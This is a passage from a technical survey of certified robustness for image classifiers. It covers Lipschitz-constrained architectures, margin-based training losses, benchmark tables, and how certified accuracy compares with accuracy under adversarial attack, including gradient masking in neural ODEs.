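Sherry and colleagues explain why this works. ReLU is the derivative of a convex function, so WᵀReLU(Wx + b) is the gradient of a convex function of x, and the block takes a gradient descent step on that function. If the step is small enough, it never moves two points further apart.

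The Jacobian shows that the factor 2/‖W‖² is small enough. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each active neuron and a 0 for each inactive one. Then

J = I − (2/‖W‖²) · WᵀDW,

which is symmetric. For any vector v of length 1, the number v · WᵀDWv is the sum of the squares of the active entries of Wv. It cannot be negative and cannot exceed ‖W‖². Hence v · Jv lies between 1 − 2 = −1 and 1, and so do all the eigenvalues of J. The spectral norm of a symmetric matrix is its largest eigenvalue in absolute value, so ‖J‖ is at most 1 at every input and the block is 1-Lipschitz.

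The branch can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, so the 1 + K rule gives a bound of 3 per block and 5.8 × 10²⁵ for 54 blocks, although the true constant of the stack is at most 1. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, for example, the block computes x − 2·ReLU(x) = −|x|, which folds the number line at zero and preserves distances on each side.

The proof requires an upper bound on ‖W‖, since an underestimate makes the step too long. Sherry and colleagues write the factor as a step size h, which must satisfy h‖W‖² ≤ 2 for ReLU. When training makes the weights too large for this, they split the block into several shorter steps with the same weights. For example, a block with h‖W‖² = 7 becomes four steps. Splitting makes the network deeper and slower but adds no parameters.

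### A separate scale for each neuron

CPL divides the whole branch by ‖W‖², so one neuron with large weights weakens all the others. If two neurons have perpendicular weight vectors of lengths 10 and 1, for example, ‖W‖² is 100. Activating the smaller neuron then lowers an eigenvalue of the Jacobian only from 1 to 0.98, so that neuron barely affects the output.

SLL, introduced in 2023, gives each neuron its own scale:

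x − 2Wᵀ T⁻¹ ReLU(Wx + b),

where T is diagonal with entries T_ii = Σⱼ |WWᵀ|_ij · qⱼ/qᵢ, and the q's are positive numbers learned in training. In the example, with both q's equal to 1, T has the entries 100 and 1. Activating either neuron then moves its eigenvalue all the way from 1 to −1. The proof is the same as for CPL. The row sums make T large enough to keep the eigenvalues of WᵀT⁻¹DW between 0 and 1, and they take no power iteration to compute.

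In the CIFAR-10 results that Hu and colleagues compile, CPL and SLL networks with 236 million parameters have almost the same CRA at a radius of 36/255 (64.4% for CPL and 64.8% for SLL). At 108/255, SLL reaches 47.1% and CPL only 33.0%, although CPL is more accurate on clean images. These differences may be due to the training losses as well as the blocks.

### A branch without an activation function

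Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, instead removed the source of the looseness. Each block of their network, LiResNet, has a linear branch and applies the activation after the addition. Because x + Wx = (I + W)x is linear, its exact Lipschitz constant is ‖I + W‖, so the bound 1 + ‖W‖ is unnecessary. For a convolution, forming I + W only requires adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself.

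Suppose W turns every vector by 90 degrees and halves its length. The 1 + K rule gives a Lipschitz bound of 1.5 per block, but ‖I + W‖ is √1.25, or about 1.12. Over 12 such blocks, the 1 + K rule gives a bound of about 130, while using ‖I + W‖ gives about 3.8. Hu and colleagues argue that 1 + K is usually loose because random directions in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Li and Papyan's finding that trained branches line up with their inputs weakens that argument. Even so, ‖I + W‖ never exceeds 1 + ‖W‖.

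A single convolution followed by an activation can represent everything a LiResNet block can. The skip connection helps only with training, by letting gradients pass through more easily. Hu and colleagues measured this benefit by training three architectures with the same loss and 256 channels. The table gives CRA at 36/255.

| Dataset | Blocks | Plain convolutional | Ordinary residual | LiResNet |
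|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 6 | 64.0% | 60.3% | 65.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 12 | 59.2% | 60.0% | 66.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18 | did not converge | 60.1% | 66.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 6 | 36.5% | 33.5% | 37.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 12 | 35.0% | 33.5% | 37.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 18 | did not converge | 33.6% | 38.0% |

The ordinary residual network does worse than the plain one at six blocks, as expected if the 1 + K rule forces training to make its branches very small. LiResNet is the only design that improves steadily with depth, but tripling the number of blocks adds only about one point.

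Hu and colleagues also put SLL layers into a LiResNet with 12 blocks and 512 channels. Its CRA on CIFAR-10 was 59.5%, compared with 66.9% for the original LiResNet. They conclude that the large SLL network's good results come mainly from its size.

### Branches with several layers

The branches of CPL and SLL contain one activation, and LiResNet's contain none, whereas an ordinary residual branch has two or three layers with activations between them. Two papers extend the guarantee to such branches. Their blocks have the form Ax + Bw, where A is a matrix on the shortcut and w is the output of a small ReLU network with weight matrices C₁, C₂ and so on. As in LipSDP, a Lipschitz bound follows if a certain matrix built from the weights has no positive eigenvalue. LipSDP checks this condition for given weights, but these designs compute the weights from formulas that ensure it always holds.

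*L-Lipschitz Gershgorin ResNet Network* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) uses Gershgorin's theorem, which places every eigenvalue of a matrix within a disc centred on a diagonal entry, with a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values of the other entries in that row. If all the discs lie to the left of zero, no eigenvalue is positive. The test is easy to apply but rejects many matrices that have no positive eigenvalues. For example, [[−1, 2], [2, −5]] has eigenvalues −0.17 and −5.83, but its first disc reaches from −3 to 1.

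In the Gershgorin network, this conservatism accumulated from layer to layer until the constraints switched off the nonlinear part. Juston and colleagues tried to fit ½·sin(x), which has a Lipschitz constant of only 1/2. The output was a straight line with every optimiser, activation and network size they used. They conclude that the design is unsuitable for approximating functions.

Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025), in *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, replace the discs with an exact test. They negate the matrix and factor the result as LDLᵀ, where L is triangular with ones on its diagonal and D is block-diagonal. The original matrix has no positive eigenvalue exactly when no block of D has a negative eigenvalue. For the matrix above, D has the entries 1 and 5 − 2²/1 = 1, so the matrix passes. The network computes its weight matrices one after another so that every block of D stays positive.

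For ReLU and a target constant of 1, the same inequality allows an identity shortcut only around a branch with one hidden layer. The first diagonal block of the sign-reversed matrix is I − AᵀA, which is zero when the shortcut is the identity. A matrix without negative eigenvalues can have a zero on its diagonal only if the rest of that row is also zero. In a branch with one hidden layer, this forces B to be −C₁ᵀ times a diagonal matrix, which gives the tied weights of CPL and SLL. With two or more hidden layers, it forces both C₁ and B to be zero, which removes the branch. The LDLᵀ network therefore replaces the identity with a learned shortcut whose norm is below the target.

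Juston and colleagues tested two versions of the design on 121 tabular datasets. LDLT-L had an average accuracy of 72.2% and a CRA of 42.9% at 72/255, while LDLT-R had 70.2% and 52.9%. LDLT-R ranked above SLL, but Sandwich layers, which place an activation between two jointly constrained matrices, had the highest CRA, at 55.9%. The formulas require a matrix factorisation for every layer, and the tests don't show how the design would perform on images, where the matrices are much larger.

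### LipNeXt

LipNeXt uses only square orthogonal matrices and trains them by optimisation on the orthogonal set. Its input X holds a list of channel values at each image position, and a block computes

σ(M Rᵀ S(R(X + p)) + b).

Here p is a learned value for each position, R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels, S shifts some channels by one pixel, and σ is the activation.

This block stays close to the identity even though, unlike a residual block, it has no skip connection. R and Rᵀ would cancel if S moved nothing, and in practice S moves only a quarter of the channels. The activation replaces three quarters of the channels with their absolute values and leaves the others unchanged. Shifts, orthogonal matrices and sign changes all preserve length, so the block's Jacobian is orthogonal wherever it exists. Stacking blocks therefore shrinks no direction locally, although the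 absolute value can bring two inputs on opposite sides of zero closer together.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem about single-channel convolutions on an image that wraps round at its edges. Such a convolution preserves all distances only if its kernel has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift. In one dimension, if a kernel had several non-zero weights, we could shift a copy of it until only the first non-zero weight of one copy and the last of the other overlapped. The two copies would then have a non-zero dot product. But both are columns of the convolution's matrix, which must be perpendicular if the convolution preserves distances.

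The argument needs the image to be at least nearly twice as wide as the kernel, but the published theorem omits this condition. On a ring of three pixels, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves all distances. The omission does not matter for small kernels on ordinary feature maps.

Without shifts, the network's clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 85.0% to 62.2% and its CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 53.6%. Shifting every channel also lowers CRA, to 67.4%, perhaps because the network then loses information about where features were. The activation matters less, and MinMax, which sorts pairs of values, gives a CRA of 72.7%.

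Each training update Δ is small, so the optimiser approximates exp(Δ) with the first few terms of its Taylor series. When Δ has a Frobenius norm below 0.05, it uses I + Δ + Δ²/2, which stretches a vector by a factor of at most about 1 + 2 × 10⁻⁷. For larger updates, it uses more terms. The approximation errors accumulate, so the optimiser resets all singular values to 1 after each pass through the data.

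Each LipNeXt update takes at most five extra matrix multiplications, and the network avoids Fourier transforms. On eight H100 GPUs, a LipNeXt with a billion parameters takes 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet, while a BRONet with 86 million takes 10.5 minutes. LipNeXt trains in the low-precision bfloat16 format, so its certificates depend on the separate checks for rounding errors.

### Making the margins large

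A Lipschitz constant of 1 limits how fast a margin can shrink as the input changes, but it does not make the margin large. A network that gives every class a score of zero is 1-Lipschitz, but its margins are all zero, so it certifies no predictions. If a 1-Lipschitz network classifies an image correctly with a margin of 0.01, the certified radius is 0.007, which is less than two steps in the value of one pixel. The training loss therefore has to reward margins of the required size.

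One simple method subtracts an offset from the correct class's score before computing the cross-entropy. With an offset of √2·L·ε, the correct class still scores highest only if its original lead exceeds the margin needed to certify radius ε. Prach and Lampert, who designed AOL, added a temperature that divides the scores. According to Brau and colleagues, a higher temperature raises CRA at large radii but lowers clean accuracy. This may explain why AOL does so well at radius 108/255 despite its low clean accuracy.

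GloRo builds the certificate into the network's output. It adds an artificial class ⊥ with the score

F_⊥(x) = max over j ≠ c of [F_j(x) + ε · ‖w_c − w_j‖ · L_g],

where c is the predicted class and ‖w_c − w_j‖ · L_g is the pairwise Lipschitz bound from the last-layer certificate. Each term is the highest score that class j could reach relative to c within the ball. If c still scores higher than ⊥, the prediction is certified. Cross-entropy over all the classes, including ⊥, then rewards larger margins and smaller Lipschitz bounds together.

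Of the competing classes, the loss depends only on the one that determines F_⊥, and lowering that class's score could let another take its place. In the LiResNet experiments, the runner-up class often changed from one pass through the data to the next. Early in training, this happened for more than 30% of images on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, but only about 10% on CIFAR-10.

Hu and colleagues therefore proposed EMMA, which acts on all the rivals at once. For an image with the label y, let K_j be the Lipschitz bound for the difference between the scores of y and j. The loss is

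−ln [ exp F_y / (exp F_y + Σ over j ≠ y of exp(F_j + ε_j · K_j)) ].

EMMA computes ε_j as (F_y − F_j)/K_j, the radius within which the bound already guarantees that y scores higher than j, and limits it to the range from 0 to ε. If j scores higher than y, ε_j is zero and the term is the same as in ordinary cross-entropy. As the network improves, ε_j grows until it reaches the target ε.

Suppose the correct class scores 2.0 and its rivals score 1.5 and 0.5, with K_j = 1 for both rivals and a target of ε = 1. The radii are 0.5 and 1.5, and EMMA caps the second at ε, so the values of ε_j are 0.5 and 1. Adding ε_j·K_j to the rivals' scores gives 2.0 and 1.5, which raises the loss from 0.60 to 0.96. An implementation has to treat ε_j as a constant when it computes gradients. Otherwise F_j + ε_j·K_j simplifies to F_y for the first rival, and the loss no longer pushes that rival's score down.

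Neither loss needs adversarial examples. Once every ε_j has reached ε, the EMMA loss is at least as large as the cross-entropy loss of any perturbed image within ε, so it can support a proof, unlike the loss that PGD finds.

The gains over a GloRo loss are modest. On LiResNet, certified robust accuracy rose from 66.2% to 66.3% on CIFAR-10, from 37.3% to 37.8% on CIFAR-100 and from 28.8% to 30.3% on Tiny-ImageNet. The gain grows with the number of classes, which fits the explanation about changing rivals.

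Cross-entropy keeps rewarding larger margins even for images that the network already certifies comfortably, although a 1-Lipschitz network has a limited capacity for large margins. Logit annealing, introduced with BRONet in 2025, reduces the reward for these images so that training concentrates on the others.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The CIFAR-10 results below come from the tables in the LipNeXt paper. The extra data are images from diffusion models.

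| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Clean | CRA at 36/255 | CRA at 72/255 | CRA at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21M | No | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| SOC | 27M | No | 76.3% | 62.6% | 48.7% | 36.0% |
| LOT | 18M | No | 77.1% | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| CPL | 236M | No | 78.5% | 64.4% | 48.0% | 33.0% |
| AOL | 136M | No | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236M | No | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
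| LiResNet | 83M | No | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68M | No | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt | 64M | No | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | No | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet | 68M | Yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt | 256M | Yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt | 512M | Yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The largest LipNeXt has the best figures in every column. But among the networks without extra data, AOL and SLL beat LipNeXt at 108/255. Quadrupling LipNeXt's size without extra data also lowers its CRA at the two larger radii. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a large network fits the training images with margins that don't carry over to new images.

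The extra images make a bigger difference than the choice of constraint. They raise BRONet's CRA by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. With generated images, seven earlier ways of constraining the weights all give a CRA between 76.4% and 78.3% at 36/255. A regularisation method that only penalises the bound reaches 78.1%, so good results don't require exact orthogonality.

On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt models for the two radii.

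| Network | Parameters | Extra data | Radius ε | Clean | CRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 36/255 | 45.6% | 35.0% |
| BRONet | 86M | No | 36/255 | 49.3% | 37.6% |
| BRONet | 86M | Yes | 36/255 | 52.3% | 40.7% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 36/255 | 55.9% | 40.3% |
| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| LiResNet | 51M | No | 1 | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LipNeXt | 1B | No | 1 | 40.2% | 21.1% |
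| LipNeXt | 2B | No | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

At ε = 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt beats BRONet trained with extra data by only half a point, despite having more than twenty times as many parameters. Its advantage is clearer at ε = 1, where it beats LiResNet by 8.2 points. However, training for the larger radius lowers clean accuracy by 16 points.

Increasing width improved CRA more consistently than increasing depth in tests on 400 ImageNet classes at ε = 1. With 32 layers, quadrupling the width raised CRA from 22.9% to 30.0%. At a fixed width of 2,048, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 layers to 26.9% with 64 but did not improve further with 128.

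Randomised smoothing has achieved higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than LiResNet at the same radius, but its guarantee is probabilistic. According to Hu and colleagues, it needs 100,000 extra runs of the network per image for an error rate of 0.1%. LiResNet can certify all 50,000 validation images in less than a minute.

### What 1-Lipschitz networks can represent

Low certified accuracy might mean that the constraint rules out functions a good classifier needs. A plain ReLU network with constrained norms cannot represent the absolute value with its full slope, because ReLU has zero gradient wherever its input is negative. For example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the layer that maps x to (x, −x) has norm √2, and so does the layer that adds the two results. Scaling both to norm 1 leaves only |x|/2.

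Sorting activations such as MinMax avoid this loss because they only rearrange values. Skip connections can also avoid it, since a CPL block with one input computes −|x| exactly. Brau and colleagues describe a more general result that Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved in 2025. On any closed and bounded set of inputs, 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLU can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with a single output as closely as desired.

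The theorem covers a two-class network with one score, but the case of several outputs is open. One could approximate each class score with a separate 1-Lipschitz network. The margin between two classes could then shrink by up to 2 per unit of input change instead of √2, so the same margin would certify a radius about 30% smaller. The theorem also does not bound the network size needed or show that training will find the right weights. For a single score, the residual ReLU architecture itself is not the obstacle, but a practical network may still be too small or badly trained.

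### Attention has no global constant

The designs above use convolutions, dense layers and shifts. Transformers rely on self-attention, which has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Self-attention replaces each token's value with a weighted average of all the tokens' values, and the weights depend on products of the tokens.

Three tokens with one value each are enough to show the problem. Let the values be a, s and −s, and set all the learned weights to 1. The output for the first token is then an average of the three values, with each value v weighted in proportion to e^(av). At a = 0 the values are weighted equally and the output is 0. Its slope there with respect to a is (2s² + 1)/3, which is 67 for s = 10 and 6,667 for s = 100, and grows without bound as s increases.

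If earlier layers keep the tokens within a fixed range, a finite bound exists, but it can be enormous, as Newhouse and colleagues found with their constrained language models. Other researchers have changed the attention formula. One version replaces the dot products with negative squared distances, but its bound grows with the number of tokens. Hu and colleagues combined Lipschitz versions of attention with their linear residual blocks, but none of the combinations came close to LiResNet's certified accuracy. They suspect the bounds for attention are still too loose. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

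### How much more data helps

In 2025, Prach and Lampert found that CRA on CIFAR-10 grows logarithmically with the number of training images. Brau and colleagues put the gain at about 5 percentage points per doubling. At that rate, BRONet's gain of 7.7 points from generated images is about what tripling the real data would give. The comparison is rough because the networks and training methods differ.

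If the trend continued, raising CRA by 20 points would take sixteen times as many images. Generating images is an easy way to get more data, but the diffusion models that made LiResNet's extra images learned from the same training set as LiResNet. The benefit also seems smaller on ImageNet, where generated images raised BRONet's CRA at 36/255 by 3.1 points.

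## Comparing certified accuracy with accuracy under attack

Certified robust accuracy (CRA) and accuracy under attack enclose a network's true robust accuracy, the share of images that it classifies both correctly and robustly. For a single network, norm, radius ε and set of test images,

CRA ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ accuracy under attack.

An attack cannot succeed on a truly robust image, but it may also fail on an image that has an adversarial input nearby.

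### Reading the gap

A certificate and an attack together divide the test images into four groups. The following shares are for Entesari and colleagues' fully connected CIFAR-10 network, which has 56.19% accuracy, at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255.

| Group | Share of test images |
|---|---|
| Misclassified without an attack | 43.81% |
| Correct, but PGD changes the prediction | 7.73% |
| Correct, with neither a certificate nor a successful attack | 1.30% |
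| Correct and certified | 47.16% |

Only 1.30% of the test inputs are neither certified as robust nor successfully attacked. Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack are therefore both close to the true robust accuracy, and a tighter certificate or a stronger attack would change them little.

A wide gap has two possible sources, because it is the sum of two differences:

(accuracy under attack − true robust accuracy) + (true robust accuracy − CRA).

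Accuracy under attack exceeds the true robust accuracy when the attack misses adversarial inputs, and certified accuracy falls below it when the certificate is loose. At a radius of 0.5, Xu and Sivaranjani's regularised MNIST network kept 95.75% accuracy under PGD, but none of its certified radii exceeded 0.021. To find the cause of such a gap, an evaluator can run a stronger attack and a tighter verifier on the images that withstood the attack but were not certified. The other images need no further work.

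If CRA is higher than accuracy under attack, something is wrong. The certifier may be faulty, like the one that certified 98.42% of MNIST images when at most 13.2% were robust. The attack may go outside the permitted ball, for instance because it measures ε after normalisation. Or the two figures may not be comparable, for instance because they come from different test images or because the network was in training mode for one test and test mode for the other. With only 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points, so a small reversal between different subsets may be due to chance.

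Evaluators have to compare the two results image by image, because totals can hide a contradiction. If a certifier approves 60 of 100 images and 70 survive the attack, the certified total is lower, as it should be, even if five of the 30 successful attacks were on certified images. One adversarial input within an image's certified radius refutes its certificate, once the evaluator has checked the input's distance in the original pixel values.

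### What a sound attack requires

PGD with the cross-entropy loss can fail simply because a network's scores are large. If the network's margin at an image is 10, multiplying all its scores by 20 raises the margin to 200 without moving the decision boundary. The softmax probabilities of the other classes are then at most e^(−200), which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number, so the computed gradient is exactly zero, PGD stays at its starting point, and accuracy under this attack rises.

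AutoAttack, the usual test suite, includes attacks that avoid this problem. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, list its four components:

- APGD-CE is a form of PGD that maximises cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size.
- APGD-DLR replaces cross-entropy with the margin divided by the difference between the highest and third-highest scores. Rescaling the scores does not change this ratio.
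- FAB looks for the closest adversarial input instead of searching a ball of fixed size.
- Square changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help. It uses only the network's outputs, so misleading gradients cannot affect it.

Under AutoAttack, an image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. None of the attacks needs tuning, so different researchers can run the same test. *Does Order Matter* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is popular because robustness figures depend strongly on the threat model, meaning the kind and size of perturbation allowed.

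A fixed suite of attacks can still miss the weakness of an unusual defence. An adaptive attack is designed around how the defence works. For example, if one component distorts the gradient, the attacker can replace it with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, then test the resulting input on the real network. If the network adds random noise, the attacker can average the gradient over many noise samples. Brau and colleagues describe how defences repeatedly withstand the known attacks until someone tries a stronger or merely better-tuned one.

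The attack also needs enough steps. Twenty steps of 0.003 cover a distance of at most 0.06, slightly less than the 0.062 needed to cross an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.031. Accuracy under attack should level off as the number of steps grows, and if it keeps falling, the attack has not converged. Restarts from random points help when success depends on the starting point. If one run succeeds on a vulnerable image with probability 0.3, ten independent runs all fail with probability 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. The evaluator has to count an image as broken if any run succeeds, because averaging accuracy across runs would hide most of the benefit.

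Minimum-norm attacks are particularly useful alongside certificates. They search for the closest adversarial input to each image, which gives a chain of distances:

certified radius ≤ distance to the decision boundary ≤ distance to the adversarial input found.

Counting the images whose last distance exceeds ε gives accuracy under attack at every ε from a single set of results. An evaluator can plot these accuracies as a curve above the CRA curve to see at which radii the two differ.

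Another check is to try adversarial inputs made for a different network. If they fool the tested network more often than an attack using its own gradients does, those gradients are misleading. The result depends on which network the inputs were made for. In tests on a public collection of robust models, *RobustBench* (2020) found that adversarial inputs transferred least well from a robust network to a non-robust one.

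### Certified networks under attack

Araujo and colleagues ran AutoAttack on their own SLL networks. On CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack exceeded CRA by up to 4.5 points at a radius of 36/255, 9.6 at 72/255, 14.1 at 108/255 and 21.7 at 1. If these maximum gaps also cover the largest SLL network, its accuracy under attack is at most the following.

| Radius (ℓ2) | CRA | Accuracy under AutoAttack, at most |
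|---|---|---|
| 36/255 | 64.8% | 69.3% |
| 72/255 | 55.7% | 65.3% |
| 108/255 | 47.1% | 61.2% |

Slightly loose certificates would usually produce a gap that widens with the radius. Suppose every certified radius is 70% of the true distance to the boundary. Images whose true distance is between ε and 1.43ε are then robust at ε but have no certificate there. This range is 0.06 wide at 36/255 and 0.18 wide at 108/255, so more images usually fall into it at the larger radius. The attack may also miss more adversarial inputs in a larger ball.

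*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2023) applied AutoAttack to an improved LiResNet. The network's CRA was higher than the earlier networks' accuracy under attack, so it is more robust than they are. This conclusion holds when both figures use the same norm, radius and images. Comparing two accuracies under attack cannot establish which network is more robust, because the attack may have missed more adversarial examples on one than on the other.

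*Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that BRONet has a CRA of 42.5% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 radius of 108/255. Against ℓ∞ perturbations, its accuracy is 68.8% at 2/255 and 21.0% at 8/255. The ℓ∞ figures appear to be accuracies under attack, because converting the ℓ2 certificates to ℓ∞ would give at most 42.5% at 2/255. The difference between 68.8% and 42.5% therefore reflects the change of norm as well as any looseness in the certificate or weakness in the attack.

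*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich et al., 2025) extended the comparison to networks that assign a class to every pixel. It certifies the share of pixels that stay correct under the worst perturbation of the whole image. Each pixel has its own certified radius, but the attacker has a single budget ε for the whole image. Changing the predictions at several pixels requires changes in separate outputs, and the squared lengths of those changes add up. The attacker can therefore change the predictions at a set of pixels only if the sum of their squared radii is at most ε².

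For example, let ε be 0.1 and let the three least robust pixels have radii of 0.06, 0.08 and 0.09. Changing the first two uses the whole perturbation budget, since 0.06² + 0.08² = 0.1², so at most two pixels can change at once, although all three have radii below 0.1. Sorting the pixels by radius and adding up the squares gives the certified accuracy for the image.

Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet photographs with three attacks designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each image. The gap between certified and attacked accuracy was small at small radii and widened as ε grew. The certificate allows for any change in the outputs up to the Lipschitz limit, and they explain that real inputs can produce fewer of these changes as ε grows. They also acknowledge that the attacks may underestimate the damage.

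### Why headline figures cannot be subtracted

Brau and colleagues give the record for accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 as 74%. That record is for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255, while the largest LipNeXt's CRA of 55.8% is for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 108/255. The 18-point difference therefore does not measure the accuracy lost by requiring a guarantee.

Neither set of perturbations contains the other. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 108/255 can change one pixel value by 108 steps, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change every value by 8 steps, for an ℓ2 length of 1.74, about four times the ℓ2 budget. An ℓ2 certificate of 108/255 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ perturbations of up to about 2/255.

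The next table shows the ℓ2 radius needed to cover each ℓ∞ radius, assuming ImageNet images of 224×224 pixels. The last column gives the margin that a 1-Lipschitz network would need for the certificate on CIFAR-10.

| ℓ∞ radius | ℓ2 radius needed, CIFAR-10 | ℓ2 radius needed, ImageNet | Margin needed, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.22 | 1.5 | 0.31 |
| 2/255 | 0.43 | 3.0 | 0.61 |
| 4/255 | 0.87 | 6.1 | 1.23 |
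| 8/255 | 1.74 | 12.2 | 2.46 |

Some conclusions carry over between norms. A CRA at ℓ2 radius ε is a valid lower bound on true robust accuracy at ℓ∞ radius ε/√d, where d is the number of input values. Accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size r is a valid upper bound on true robust accuracy at ℓ2 radius r√d. BRONet's 21.0% accuracy under an ℓ∞ attack of size 8/255 therefore means that at most 21.0% of the test images are robust at an ℓ2 radius of 1.74.

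The 21.0% can also be compared with the 74% record, because both refer to ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255. The difference is 53 points, about three times the 18 points from the mismatched comparison. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of certification either, because the two networks were trained differently. BRONet was trained for small ℓ2 perturbations and, in this version, without generated images. The record network used adversarial training with 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Brau and colleagues cite a scaling law which predicts that reaching the plateau of about 90% would take around 10³⁰ operations.

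The record network may be robust even though it has no certificate. *RobustBench* found a clear relationship between the local Lipschitz constants of its ℓ∞ models and their accuracy under attack. But these models have no proven lower limit close to their accuracy under attack, so a better attack could still reduce that accuracy.

For a fair comparison with 1-Lipschitz networks, an adversarially trained network should come from the ℓ2 ranking in *RobustBench*, which uses a radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10. This is slightly above 108/255, so the evaluator has to recompute CRA at 0.5. It is best to report both CRA and accuracy under the same attack for each network. The difference between the two networks' accuracies under attack estimates how much robustness the constrained design loses, and the gap between each network's CRA and its accuracy under attack shows how much of its robustness remains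 unproved.

### The case of neural differential equations

In 2020, Chu and colleagues reported that neural differential equations were robust without adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 network was 69.94% accurate on clean images and 59.15% accurate under a 40-step PGD attack with changes of 8/255. A ResNet-50 was 89.60% accurate on clean images and 0% accurate under the same attack. In a separate 20-step test, their network was 59.06% accurate, while three adversarially trained ResNet-18s were between 41.61% and 44.72% accurate.

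Chu and colleagues attributed the result to a stability bound, the factor e^(KT) derived earlier for a total time T. Their CIFAR-10 network ran for T = 500, so the bound guarantees amplification below 10 only if K is below 0.0046, and they did not measure K. At K = 0.1, the bound is about 5 × 10²¹, so it cannot explain the result unless the branch's output barely changed with its input.

The MNIST results show that the attacks missed many adversarial inputs. When each pixel value could change by up to 0.5, the network kept 75.23% accuracy under PGD and 97.48% under the single-step attack FGSM. But if pixel values run from 0 to 1, changes of up to 0.5 are enough to turn any image into a uniform grey square. The network can assign only one class to that square, so only images of that class can be robust. The most common digit makes up about 11% of the MNIST test set, so the true robust accuracy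 was at most about 11%.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy under FGSM was 60.70% at 8/255 and 60.67% at 20/255. This is another warning sign, because a much larger perturbation should reduce accuracy more if the gradient points in a useful direction. Chu and colleagues also tried Boundary Attack, which uses only the predicted class. They acknowledged that the network seemed to fail against it on CIFAR-10 but kept their conclusion about natural robustness.

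Huang, Yu and colleagues (2020) investigated similar results in their own networks in *Adversarial Robustness of Stabilized NeuralODEs Might be from Obfuscated Gradients*. They replaced parts of a ten-layer ResNet with differential equations whose two weight matrices are W and −Wᵀ. SONet uses these equations throughout, while SOBlock uses one only in place of the first layer. They trained both networks naturally. For comparison, they trained a standard ten-layer ResNet adversarially with TRADES, which penalises differences between the predictions for clean and perturbed images.

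The table gives the wider versions' accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each pixel value can change by up to 0.031. The CW attack uses a loss based on differences between scores, and SPSA estimates its search direction from the network's outputs alone.

| Network | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 1,000 steps | CW | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONet | 89.36% | 61.62% | 24.25% | 11.20% | 15.10% |
| SOBlock | 91.57% | 62.35% | 55.43% | 0% | 11.68% |
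| ResNet, TRADES | 76.29% | 45.24% | 44.70% | 39.77% | 65.97% |

After 20 steps of PGD, SONet and SOBlock, the two networks based on differential equations, appear more robust than the adversarially trained network. More steps reduce SONet's accuracy a lot but SOBlock's only a little. The CW attack, however, makes SOBlock misclassify every image, so accuracy that levels off under PGD is not sufficient evidence that the attack works. SPSA is normally weaker than PGD because it uses less information, as it is on the TRADES network. It is far stronger than PGD on SONet and SOBlock, which is a typical sign of gradient masking.

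Huang and colleagues traced the masking to the numerical solver. SONet and SOBlock used dopri5, as did Chu and colleagues. This solver compares two approximations at each step and changes the step size to keep the estimated error within a tolerance. The step sizes change as PGD alters the image, and Huang and colleagues argue that this disturbs the gradients.

Huang and colleagues tested the explanation by training SOBlock and an ordinary neural differential equation with different solvers, this time using a larger residual network as the base for SOBlock. With fixed steps, both models had 0% accuracy under 20-step PGD. With dopri5 at its loosest tolerance, SOBlock had 71.20% and the ordinary model had 42.69%. Tightening the tolerance a hundredfold lowered these figures only to 63.87% and 36.19%, so large numerical errors are at most part of the cause. They trained a separate network for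 each solver, so the weights also differed. The CW and SPSA results are stronger evidence because they come from the same networks that had resisted PGD.

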